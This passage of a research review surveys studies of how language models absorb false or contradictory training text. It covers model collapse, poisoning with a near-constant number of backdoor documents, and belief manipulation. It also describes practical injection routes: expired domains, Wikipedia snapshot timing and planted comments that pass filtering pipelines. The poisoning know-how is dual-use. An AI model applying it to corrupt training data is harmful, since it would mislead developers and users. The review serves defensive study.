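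Although error may stay bounded, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data ends up worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* also cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers define "collapse" differently, and *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions in the literature. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, collapse means that error keeps growing from one generation to the next. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares the model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, so a model can count as collapsed even if its error does not keep growing.

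The largest experiment on mixing AI-generated and ordinary text covers a single generation. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of training data, a mix of one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. AI-written textbooks did worse than ordinary pages, both alone and as two-thirds of a mix, so the kind of AI text matters as well as the amount. However, Kang and colleagues produced their AI text for training, and much of what a crawler collects will be less useful.

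On present evidence, collapse is therefore unlikely to ruin models whose developers keep older text. But these experiments measure loss, and AI-written pages can also spread factual errors. If a popular chatbot gets a date wrong and hundreds of sites publish its answer, the next crawl will contain hundreds of pages that repeat the chatbot's mistake. Held-out loss would not reveal the error, because the held-out pages come from the same crawl and repeat it too.

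## What training does with contradictory claims: two controlled experiments

Unlike NELL, a language model does not count the evidence for a claim before learning it, so when two claims in its training data contradict each other, it may learn the false one. To measure which one it learns, researchers need training text in which they know which claim is true and how often each appears.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch, much as in pretraining, on mathematics problems that came with both right and wrong solutions. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) took models that already gave many of the right answers and trained them further on true and false versions of the same facts, much as one would update an existing model.

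### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Krestnikov's main training sets contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step working. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format, so the model could not use frequency or style to identify the correct solution.

One problem asks the reader to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct working multiplies out the bracket to get 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15. Krestnikov produced the wrong solutions in two ways:

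- Random errors differed from problem to problem. Here, the working might slip in the last step and end with 2x + 11.
- Consistent errors applied one false rule to every problem of the same type. For brackets, the rule was to multiply only the first term, which here gives 2x + 5.

Random errors are like the mistakes that many websites make independently, while a consistent rule is more like a false claim that many websites repeat.

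### Why comparing pairs of answers overstates the effect

The usual test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and counts how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. This is misleading when a mistake can take many forms. Suppose a problem has twelve possible wrong answers, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4%. The correct answer comes out ahead in every comparison, even though the wrong answers together are just as likely.

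Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong answer that the error-generating program could have produced, an average of 12 per problem, and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + the sum of P(error) over all possible errors].

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%, no matter how many forms the errors can take. The table gives this score for both kinds of error, and the pair test result for random errors.

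| Parameters | Random errors, pairs won | Random errors, share | Consistent errors, share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gives the correct answer 59.0% of the probability against random errors. This is a modest preference, 9 points above the neutral score of 50%, whereas the pair test suggests 37 points. The share was almost the same, 59.4%, on a second set of problems, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution.

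The smaller models are bad at mathematics and put probability on wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their low shares don't mean that they prefer errors. In a related test with no wrong solutions in the training data, the smallest model put only 64.1% of its probability on the correct answer, while the largest put 99.7% on it.

Models of every size show no preference between the correct rule and a consistent false one. Each problem here has only one wrong answer, so the overstatement cannot arise. The shares fall slightly below 50% because the false answers are a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

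### Random errors also split the vote

Pair tests exaggerate how much a model prefers the truth because its errors are spread over many different answers, but this spread is useful in practice. A model that always gives its most probable answer can be correct even if it assigns most of the probability to errors, as long as no single error is as probable as the correct answer. Likewise, in the voting arithmetic, seven correct websites could outvote scattered mistakes.

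Krestnikov had the models solve 500 new problems by choosing the most probable next token at each step. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of them after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. The 3.5-million-parameter models solved 31.1% and 20.8%, respectively.

The preference also persisted when random errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four different errors for every correct solution, a model that reproduced those frequencies would give the correct answer 20%. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 36%, or 31% when all the answers had the same length.

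Consistent errors won more often when they were more common in the training data. In a test of the smallest models, the false rule won 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the solutions, and 90% when it made up 80%. A modest majority in the training data can therefore decide most individual answers. If a model assigns a probability of 60% to the false answer and 40% to the true one, and always picks the more probable answer, it will be wrong every time.

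### Errors that a model can predict

One consistent rule, which added a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct, did worse than the others. The correct answer scored 55.6% against this rule at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but the correct steps elsewhere in the working may have counted against the false one.

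Another result seems to fit that idea. When problems that followed a consistent false rule also included checks against other kinds of mathematics, the correct version won 60–71% of pairs, compared with about half without the checks. This suggests that a false rule is weaker when it has to agree with other material. But Krestnikov did not calculate the share for this test, so the result may partly reflect the flaw in pair tests.

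A further experiment tested whether it matters if a model can predict the error. The false answer was now the correct product plus one of ten fixed numbers. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of the ten to add. In harder versions, the choice depended on two or three digits. Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. These are the results at 474 million parameters, for answers of equal length.

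| What determined the false answer | Correct answer's share |
| --- | --- |
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem, in a way the models never learned | 54.8% |
| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.9% |

The correct answer did best when the errors were unpredictable and worst when they followed an easily learned pattern. Models of up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast between random and easily learned errors.

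The correct answer's share was 43.4%, but it still got 65.1% when compared with only the false answer that the pattern predicted. The remaining probability went to other wrong answers, so the models may have been less sure of the correct answer without preferring the false one. The training sets also used different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at the underlying arithmetic.

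### Wikipedia, and the claims Krestnikov withdrew

Krestnikov also trained models on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs in which a program had altered the names. In the consistent version, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Half the training text was true and half was altered. On new paragraphs, the models preferred the true version in 45.9–48.7% of pairs, so they again did not favor the truth over a consistent falsehood.

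When the program replaced names at random, the models preferred the true paragraph about 70% of the time. There are so many possible false paragraphs that a model with no preference for truth would pick the true one in nearly every comparison, so this result doesn't show such a preference. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from it.

"Compression" in the paper's title refers to the theory behind the experiments. A program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. One false rule takes few bits to store, whereas thousands of unrelated mistakes must each be stored separately, so training might favor the truth over unrelated mistakes but not over a single false rule. According to the first version of the paper, the preference for truth grows as the false system becomes more complex.

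Krestnikov has since withdrawn that claim. The main evidence for it came from training sets with several false rules, where the program chose one at random for each problem. With two false rules instead of one, the correct answer won 79% of paired comparisons, up from 47%. But its share of probability went from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule only split the probability of the false answers in two. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models actively favor consistent errors and that the preference against random errors appears at every model size.

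### Updating a model that already knows the answer

Krestnikov's models had no earlier knowledge that could counter a false rule. A developer updating a model, by contrast, starts with one that has already seen the true answer many times. Churina and colleagues tested how much this earlier exposure protects against false claims, using four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers paired well-known facts with plausible false alternatives, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France, or 79 and 78 for the atomic number of gold. They then wrote many versions of each statement in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic papers. The models trained on about 48,000 of these texts, covering 52 subjects. In different runs, the false versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or all of the text.

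The researchers define a model's "belief" as the difference between two log-likelihoods:

belief = ln P(true answer | question) − ln P(false answer | question).

Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Marseille 0.03 as the capital of France. The difference in log probability is ln(0.60/0.03), or about 3.0. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.40, the difference becomes ln(0.10/0.40), or about −1.4, and Marseille is now the more probable answer. Each fact has only one false alternative, so probability is not divided among several false answers. Longer answers still tend to get lower scores, but this affects the scores before and after an update alike.

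The researchers also had the models write out their answers. With 10% false text, they gave the planted false answer 5–9% of the time. With 50%, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and with 90% or more, over 55%. The largest model had the highest rate, about 64%. Typically another 25–35% of answers matched neither the true answer nor the planted one.

The paper's abstract states that "moderate poisoning (50–100%)" flips over 55% of responses, but in these results, 50% poisoning flipped at most 33%.

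The models seem to have roughly reproduced the mix of true and false claims in the update. In the 10% run for the 3-billion-parameter model, 8% of answers were false, 64% were correct and 28% were neither. Of the answers that matched either the true or the false version, 11% were therefore false, close to the 10% in the training text. The same calculation gives 36% to 51% for the 50% runs. The models' earlier knowledge gave them little protection, if any. However, Churina and colleagues report the proportion only for each update as a whole, so false versions may have been more common for some facts than for others.

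### Sudden flips and late layers

During training, the models' preferences often stayed stable for a long time and then switched quickly. When all the text was false, preferences shifted visibly after about 1,000 of roughly 12,000 training steps. Each step used four texts, so by then the model had been trained on about 77 false texts per subject on average.

Churina and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable after hearing it repeatedly. They suggest that a false association stays hidden until it passes a threshold. But part of the suddenness may come from the measurement, because a preference for one answer can weaken gradually before a small further change puts another answer ahead.

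*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) found evidence of such hidden weakening. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 500 false statements per country about the capitals of several countries. For some countries the model still preferred the true capital, but its lead over the false one was only 0.15 on a log scale, compared with 18.4 in a model trained on true statements instead. A test that records only right or wrong answers would miss almost all of that change.

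Churina and colleagues used a method called the "logit lens" to find where in the model the change happens. It estimates which answer the model would give if it stopped after a particular layer, one of the successive processing steps between the question and the answer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the false preference appeared mainly from layer 25 onward. In one case, the model favored "cheetah" as the fastest animal until about layer 26, then switched to the planted answer, "tiger".

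The researchers partly reversed the change by running an unpoisoned version of the model on the same question and copying its internal state at one layer into the poisoned model. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in the late layers. Strong false preferences were harder to reverse. The method helps locate the change, but developers couldn't use it as a repair because it requires running an unpoisoned model on every question. It also doesn't prove that the poisoned model still stores the true answer, since a state copied from a late layer may already contain that answer.

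Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, independently found that conflicts emerge in a model's later layers. They trained four models on biographies of invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as where the person had studied. GPT-2 XL became steadily more certain of its answer until layer 40 of 48. After that, its uncertainty rose if it had been trained on conflicting biographies and kept falling if it had not. Copying internal states worked less well for facts about real people and events. At the most effective layer for invented people, it changed GPT-2 XL's answer in 21% of cases, compared with 9% for real-world facts.

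### Side effects and weaker effects in use

The models in *Layer of Truth* got much worse at HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 58% to between 31% and 37% on average, where guessing would give 25%. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which also states that false facts can replace true ones "without degrading overall performance".

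Training on a narrow set of repetitive statements seems to have caused most of this decline in the 3-billion-parameter model, although Churina and colleagues attribute it to the false text. In their comparison, the model lost 12 to 16 points on average in the poisoned runs, and 15 to 17 points by the later stages of a run with only true text. The loss was also no larger with 100% false text than with 10%. The researchers did not run the same comparison for the 7-billion-parameter model.

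Tian and Rizoiu found the same pattern in a 9-billion-parameter model they trained on false capitals. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.4 points, but was only 0.3 points below that of a model trained the same way on true capitals.

They also tested whether a model that gives a false answer goes on to use it. In their game, a program has to pick a country's capital from eight cities using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities. After 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 96–100% of direct comparisons, but their answers in the game led the program to it only 3–21% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu, like Churina and colleagues, used direct questions, which may therefore exaggerate how far a false fact has spread through a model's other knowledge.

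Direct questions can also overstate how well retraining repairs a model. In one experiment, false statements had replaced all the true ones about certain capitals, and the researchers then trained the model on the true statements again. It preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the program found the right city in only 11% of games, about the same as guessing. The program succeeded in 88% of games with a model that had received the same extra training but had never seen the false statements. When the original training had included the true statements alongside the false ones, retraining restored most of the ability.

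### Why 50% false text does not mean half the web

The updates in *Layer of Truth* contained only statements about the chosen facts. A real update covers millions of subjects, and nobody could make half of it false. The results are more relevant to the share of false text on a single subject, which can be high if few pages cover that subject. But the other text in a normal update might weaken the effect, which these experiments did not test. They also covered only 52 subjects and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

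Tian and Rizoiu came closer to a realistic mix of training data in a study of the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. In New South Wales, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Facebook posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 passages based on these posts, which made up 1.76% of the update. The rest was mostly unrelated text.

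When asked about the fires, the models trained on the false passages answered 15 of 36 times that police had arrested people for arson. The figure was 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so a search for the planted number would have missed more than half of them. The study covers a single claim, and the results varied between training runs, from 2 to 8 false answers out of 12. But it shows that false text can change a model's answers on a subject even when it is only a small part of an update.

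Another experiment kept the true statements in the data, as a real web crawl usually would. Each of the chosen countries had 465 true statements about its capital. When the researchers added 500 false ones, making 52% of the statements false, the models preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000 false statements, or 68%, they preferred it in every case. This result would be expected if models roughly reproduce frequencies and then choose the more common answer.

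### How frequency shapes what models learn from the web

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency also matters in ordinary training data. How often a fact appears strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, in many languages and from early in training. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that when a few people appear very often in the data, models start learning sooner but then acquire knowledge more slowly, because the speed depends mostly on how often the rarest people appear.

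How often a fact appears in the training data only partly determines whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models sometimes forget facts that appear more than 1,000 times and learn others that appear ten times or fewer. Learning may also depend on when a fact appears during training and how the text refers to the people and places involved.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions that real web pages answer differently, with independent sources supporting each answer. For example, some pages give Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The researchers then asked 32 models these questions without web access.

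The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one answer to almost all the other questions. Models were more likely to give both when more documents supported the less common answer, and more likely to give only one when the gap in support was wider. These are only correlations, because Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public collection and could not see what most of the models had trained on. But they suggest that training often preserves the more common claim and loses the fact that sources disagree, which leaves users with no sign that the answer needs checking.

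The experiments support part of the case for learning from many sources. Unrelated mistakes partly cancel out, both because they are spread across many wrong answers and because training seems to favor the correct answer slightly. Neither effect reliably protects against a false claim that many pages repeat in the same form. Whether a model learns such a claim depends mostly on how much true text on the subject it also sees. A backdoor's trigger phrase appears almost nowhere outside the poisoned documents, so there is little other text to counteract them. This may be one reason about 250 of them were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

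## How many poisoned documents it takes, and how long their effect lasts

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tried. They were testing an assumption from earlier work on poisoned pretraining, that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data. If that were so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text.

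### The experiment

The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for making the best use of a computing budget, so the largest models saw 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

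Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Such a backdoor could make a chatbot useless whenever the trigger appears, but it would not make the chatbot state anything untrue. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into a chatbot.

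The attack counted as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, which meant the text was noticeably broken. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a piece of text is. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens had a geometric average probability of 1 in 50.

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The backdoor appeared at about the same point in training for large and small models, once they had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

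### Poison count and poison share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the 0.1% share Zhang and colleagues used in most of their experiments. The last row extrapolates to 10 trillion tokens, far more than either team used.

| Training data | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
| --- | --- | --- |
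| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens (not tested) | 0.000004% | about 6 million |

The attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. A larger training set therefore makes the attack easier, because it draws on more pages where someone could place the same 250 documents. If success depended on the share, an attacker would need over 20 times as many documents for the 13-billion-parameter model as for the smallest one.

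Zhang and colleagues reported poison as a share of training data, but their results fit a constant count fairly well. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens and lowered the share of gibberish poison in tenfold steps. The backdoor clearly worked at 0.001% (1 million tokens) and above, but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues' threshold falls between those two amounts, at somewhere from 168,000 tokens (100 documents) to 420,000.

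No one knows whether 250 documents would be enough to poison a commercial model. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, point out that developers now train on far more text per parameter than Souly and colleagues did. Godey and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens that included harmless poison, and released the models so that others can study its effect.

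### When the model sees the poison

To study timing, Souly and colleagues used a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They resumed the original training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poisoned text mixed in. When they varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, the backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had been trained on.

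Pythia's original training took 143,000 steps, each on a batch of 1,024 passages. The researchers trained copies of the model from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 on batches of only poisoned passages. After about four batches, all three copies had learned the backdoor well. A nearly finished model was therefore no harder to poison than one a quarter of the way through, even though it had been trained on far more clean text.

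Four full batches hold about 4,100 passages, far more than 250. One likely reason for the difference is that the model saw them in only four steps. Souly and colleagues found that packing more poison into each batch made each passage less effective, and they suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour. An attacker who publishes on the web cannot control the training order, so planted documents would usually be spread across batches, which makes each one more effective.

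The researchers then continued training on only clean text, usually for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. This is slightly more than one monthly update in the larger TiC-LM runs. The German backdoor weakened slowly but did not disappear. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so clean steps 100 to 1,000 removed about as much of the effect as steps 10 to 100. The speed also depended on how the poison had been arranged, but in no consistent way. One model lost its backdoor faster than another at first but had kept more of it after 3,000 steps.

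Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. Training on clean data soon stopped these false activations but weakened the response to the real trigger much more slowly, so the backdoor became harder to discover by accident. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor fades in the same way.

### The effect on general quality

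The share does matter for how much poison damages a model's ordinary output. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with different shares of poison, which was again gibberish or a change of language after a trigger. They compared each model with one trained in the same way on clean text, using clean pages that neither had seen. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

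Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the increase, ε is the poison share, C sets the overall size of the damage, and a sets how quickly the damage grows with the share. If a is 1, ten times as much poison does ten times as much damage. As an invented example, if a were 1.5 and a 1% share of poison raised perplexity by 2%, a 0.1% share would raise it by 2% divided by 10^1.5, or about 0.06%.

Halder and colleagues found that the exponent a is generally not a whole number and that it changes with model size and training time. This is surprising because a simple argument gives exactly 2. Ideal training ends with the parameters at a minimum of the loss. A small share ε of poison moves them a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of the distance, so the increase in loss should be proportional to ε².

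Their proposed explanation involves rare material, which they studied by solving a simplified regression model where a few extreme examples carry much of the information. In this model, the exponent depends on the amount of clean data per parameter. Plentiful clean data dilutes the poison everywhere. With little clean data, the poison does not reach most parameters, but a single poisoned example can dominate the ones it does reach. In one version of the model, the exponent is 1 with plenty of clean data and 0.5 with little, so a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and about 3 in the second. The researchers acknowledge that applying this to real language models requires assumptions they have not established.

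These results are consistent with a backdoor needing a constant number of poisoned documents, because a backdoor can work perfectly while the model's ordinary output hardly changes. Souly and colleagues ran eight standard tests on a poisoned Pythia model, and every score was within about one percentage point of the original model's. A developer therefore can't rule out a backdoor by checking that an update hasn't reduced the model's general quality.

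### False claims without a trigger

There is less evidence on belief manipulation. Zhang and colleagues planted 100 biased comparisons in training data, half about products and half about facts, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The poisoned documents, which made up 0.1% of the data, were short chats in which the assistant always favored the planted answer. The researchers trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, then post-trained them and tested them on reworded questions. The poisoned models still favored the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts.

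At that share, the training data contained about 1 million poisoned tokens for each comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts only in the gibberish attack, so their experiments do not show how little text can plant a false belief.

Alber and colleagues tested a much smaller share in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They put AI-written medical misinformation into the Pile, a widely used training collection, and examined the resulting models. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The common tests for medical language models did not detect the poisoning, according to NYU Langone, where the research team is based. TechSpot adds that poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

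A 4.8% increase in how often a model gives bad answers is small, whereas the gibberish backdoor worked almost every time. The two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a few thousand documents can change some of a model's answers on a well-covered subject, but not most of them.

Alber and colleagues also estimated that poisoning the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This estimate keeps the poisoned share of the training data at 0.001%. If the number of articles mattered instead of their share, as it does for backdoors, 2,000 would still be enough.

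Nobody seems to have tested whether the number of documents needed to teach a model a false claim is fixed or grows with the training data, and the answer probably depends on the subject. In the controlled experiments on contradictory claims, what a model learned depended mostly on the balance of true and false text about the same fact. A larger crawl contains more accurate pages about vaccines, so an attacker should need more false articles too. For an obscure subject with ten accurate pages on the whole web, a larger crawl adds no more accurate pages, and a fixed number of false ones could be enough for a model of any size.

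### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Because standard tests missed the poisoning, Alber and colleagues built a check that compares medical statements in a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check works with any model, regardless of how a falsehood got into it.

In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, according to NYU Langone. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, gives an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught (R) with the share of alarms that are correct (P) as 2PR/(P + R). The two figures imply that P was about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. Harmful answers should be rarer in ordinary use than in a test of poisoned models, so a larger proportion of alarms would be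 false.

The method is also poorly suited to a model that is meant to stay current. The graph won't include a new, correct medical finding until someone adds it, so the check could flag the same facts that an update was meant to include in the model's training. Someone also has to decide which sources to use for the graph, and few subjects have databases as thorough as medicine's.

### What later training removes

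Post-training gives some indication of how well planted behaviour survives. Zhang and colleagues trained their poisoned models first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of their four attacks survived: the planted beliefs, a backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions, and the gibberish backdoor, which still worked on up to 100% of prompts. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, often made the models produce incoherent text when triggered, but it did not make them consistently less safe than clean models.

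Souly and colleagues found that their German backdoor almost vanished from Pythia after they trained the model on 2,000 examples that taught the opposite behaviour by answering even German questions in English. About 100 examples of this kind cut a similar backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. They also planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model during fine-tuning, then trained the model on harmless conversations unrelated to the backdoor. This also removed nearly all of the effect, but took about 100,000 examples.

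Later training therefore seems to remove planted behaviour much faster when it addresses the same behaviour. This could explain why safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, defeated the only one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks that it addressed directly. They offer another possible explanation, that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026) finds that backdoors can also survive clean fine-tuning in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. The fine-tuning reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 40% and 49%.

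### Models that are updated repeatedly

No published experiment appears to follow poison in a language model through a series of pretraining updates. Souly and colleagues' clean training comes closest, but it covers only about as much text as one update. The rest of this section is therefore inference from experiments on single training runs.

Each update gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. Because success depended on the total number of poisoned documents across a wide range of shares of the training data, 25 documents in each of ten updates might do as much as 250 in one, if the model retains enough of the effect between updates. The low learning rates that developers use for updates could make poisoning harder. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo at a sixteenth of the highest learning rate they tried, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success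 rose from 20 to 90. But a clean update at a low learning rate also changes the model less, so it may leave more of the effect of earlier poisoning in place.

Updates on clean data should weaken false beliefs faster than backdoors. An ordinary crawl contains true statements about Mount Everest, which contradict the planted claim, but almost no page will contain a backdoor's secret trigger followed by normal text. A backdoor would therefore fade only as a side effect of learning other things, and if the decline is logarithmic, each update would remove less of it than the one before.

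However, replay can bring poisoned documents back into training. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) describes how models for networked devices could train repeatedly on poisoned examples in their store of old data, which would stabilize the backdoor. These are not language models, and their stores are small, so a few poisoned examples can make up a large part of what they replay.

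TiC-LM spreads its replay much more thinly. Suppose a model learns from 250 poisoned documents in the fourteenth crawl, and half of every update is reserved for older crawls. If replay samples each old crawl evenly, the next update would include about 18 poisoned documents from that crawl, and the hundredth update after it would include about 2. Over those 100 updates, the model would see poisoned documents about 530 more times, over twice the original number. It is an open question whether so few in each update would outweigh the clean text around them.

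Replay might even help against false beliefs. If a poisoning campaign begins this year, earlier crawls contain the true claim and none of the campaign's pages, so replaying them would keep some of that text in every update. The benefit would shrink as poisoned crawls accumulate, and there would be none for subjects on which nothing true was published before the campaign.

A developer who discovers the poisoned documents can delete them from the replay data, but this doesn't change the model's parameters. The reliable remedy is to restore a copy of the model from before the poison arrived and repeat the later updates without it. To do this, the developer must know when the poison arrived.

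## How planted text gets from web pages into training data

In the poisoning experiments described so far, researchers put the poisoned text directly into the training data. An outside attacker has to publish the text on the web and hope that a crawler collects it and the developer's filters keep it.

### Expired domains and predictable snapshots

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined whether an attacker could do this in practice and found two weaknesses that would allow it.

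One weakness affects datasets that are only lists of web addresses, mostly of images, with a caption for each. Their makers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads them later, when the content at an address may have changed. Some website names will also have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. In 2022, expired names accounted for 0.29% of a new dataset of 2.3 billion images and 6.5% of a small dataset from 2010. Buying enough expired names to control 0.01% of a large dataset would have cost as little as $60. When researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a 400-million-image dataset, the model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had already exploited the weakness and found none.

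Dataset maintainers can guard against altered images by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes at all. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues first examined added hashes, but three datasets released later did not include them. Checking hashes also excludes images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

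The other weakness is that developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which preserve whatever an article contained when it was copied, even though volunteers remove most vandalism quickly. Because the copying followed a predictable schedule, an attacker could have made false edits just before it. From past editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia did nothing else to stop them. In practice, Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers. Most of the other languages they studied were more exposed, with a median of 8.2%.

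They recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that it could include editors' corrections. A one-day delay would catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem and has since been moving to a new export system. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* lists guaranteed service levels as a reason for the move. It is unclear whether the new system also closes the timing gap.

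Neither fix works for the web as a whole, where nobody holds a trusted original or reviews every change. Carlini and colleagues suggest cross-checking instead, such as accepting a caption for an image only if many websites use it. An attacker would then need access to many websites, which public comment sections can provide.

### Comments on other people's pages

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text in a public comment would end up in training data. They took real pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, replaced existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the open software used to prepare Olmo 3's training data. They did not post anything on live websites.

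Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities of passing each stage:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

| Stage | Share that passes |
| --- | --- |
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
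| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages. The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15%, but multiplying the stages gives 0.13%. Either figure is a small share of Common Crawl, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data.

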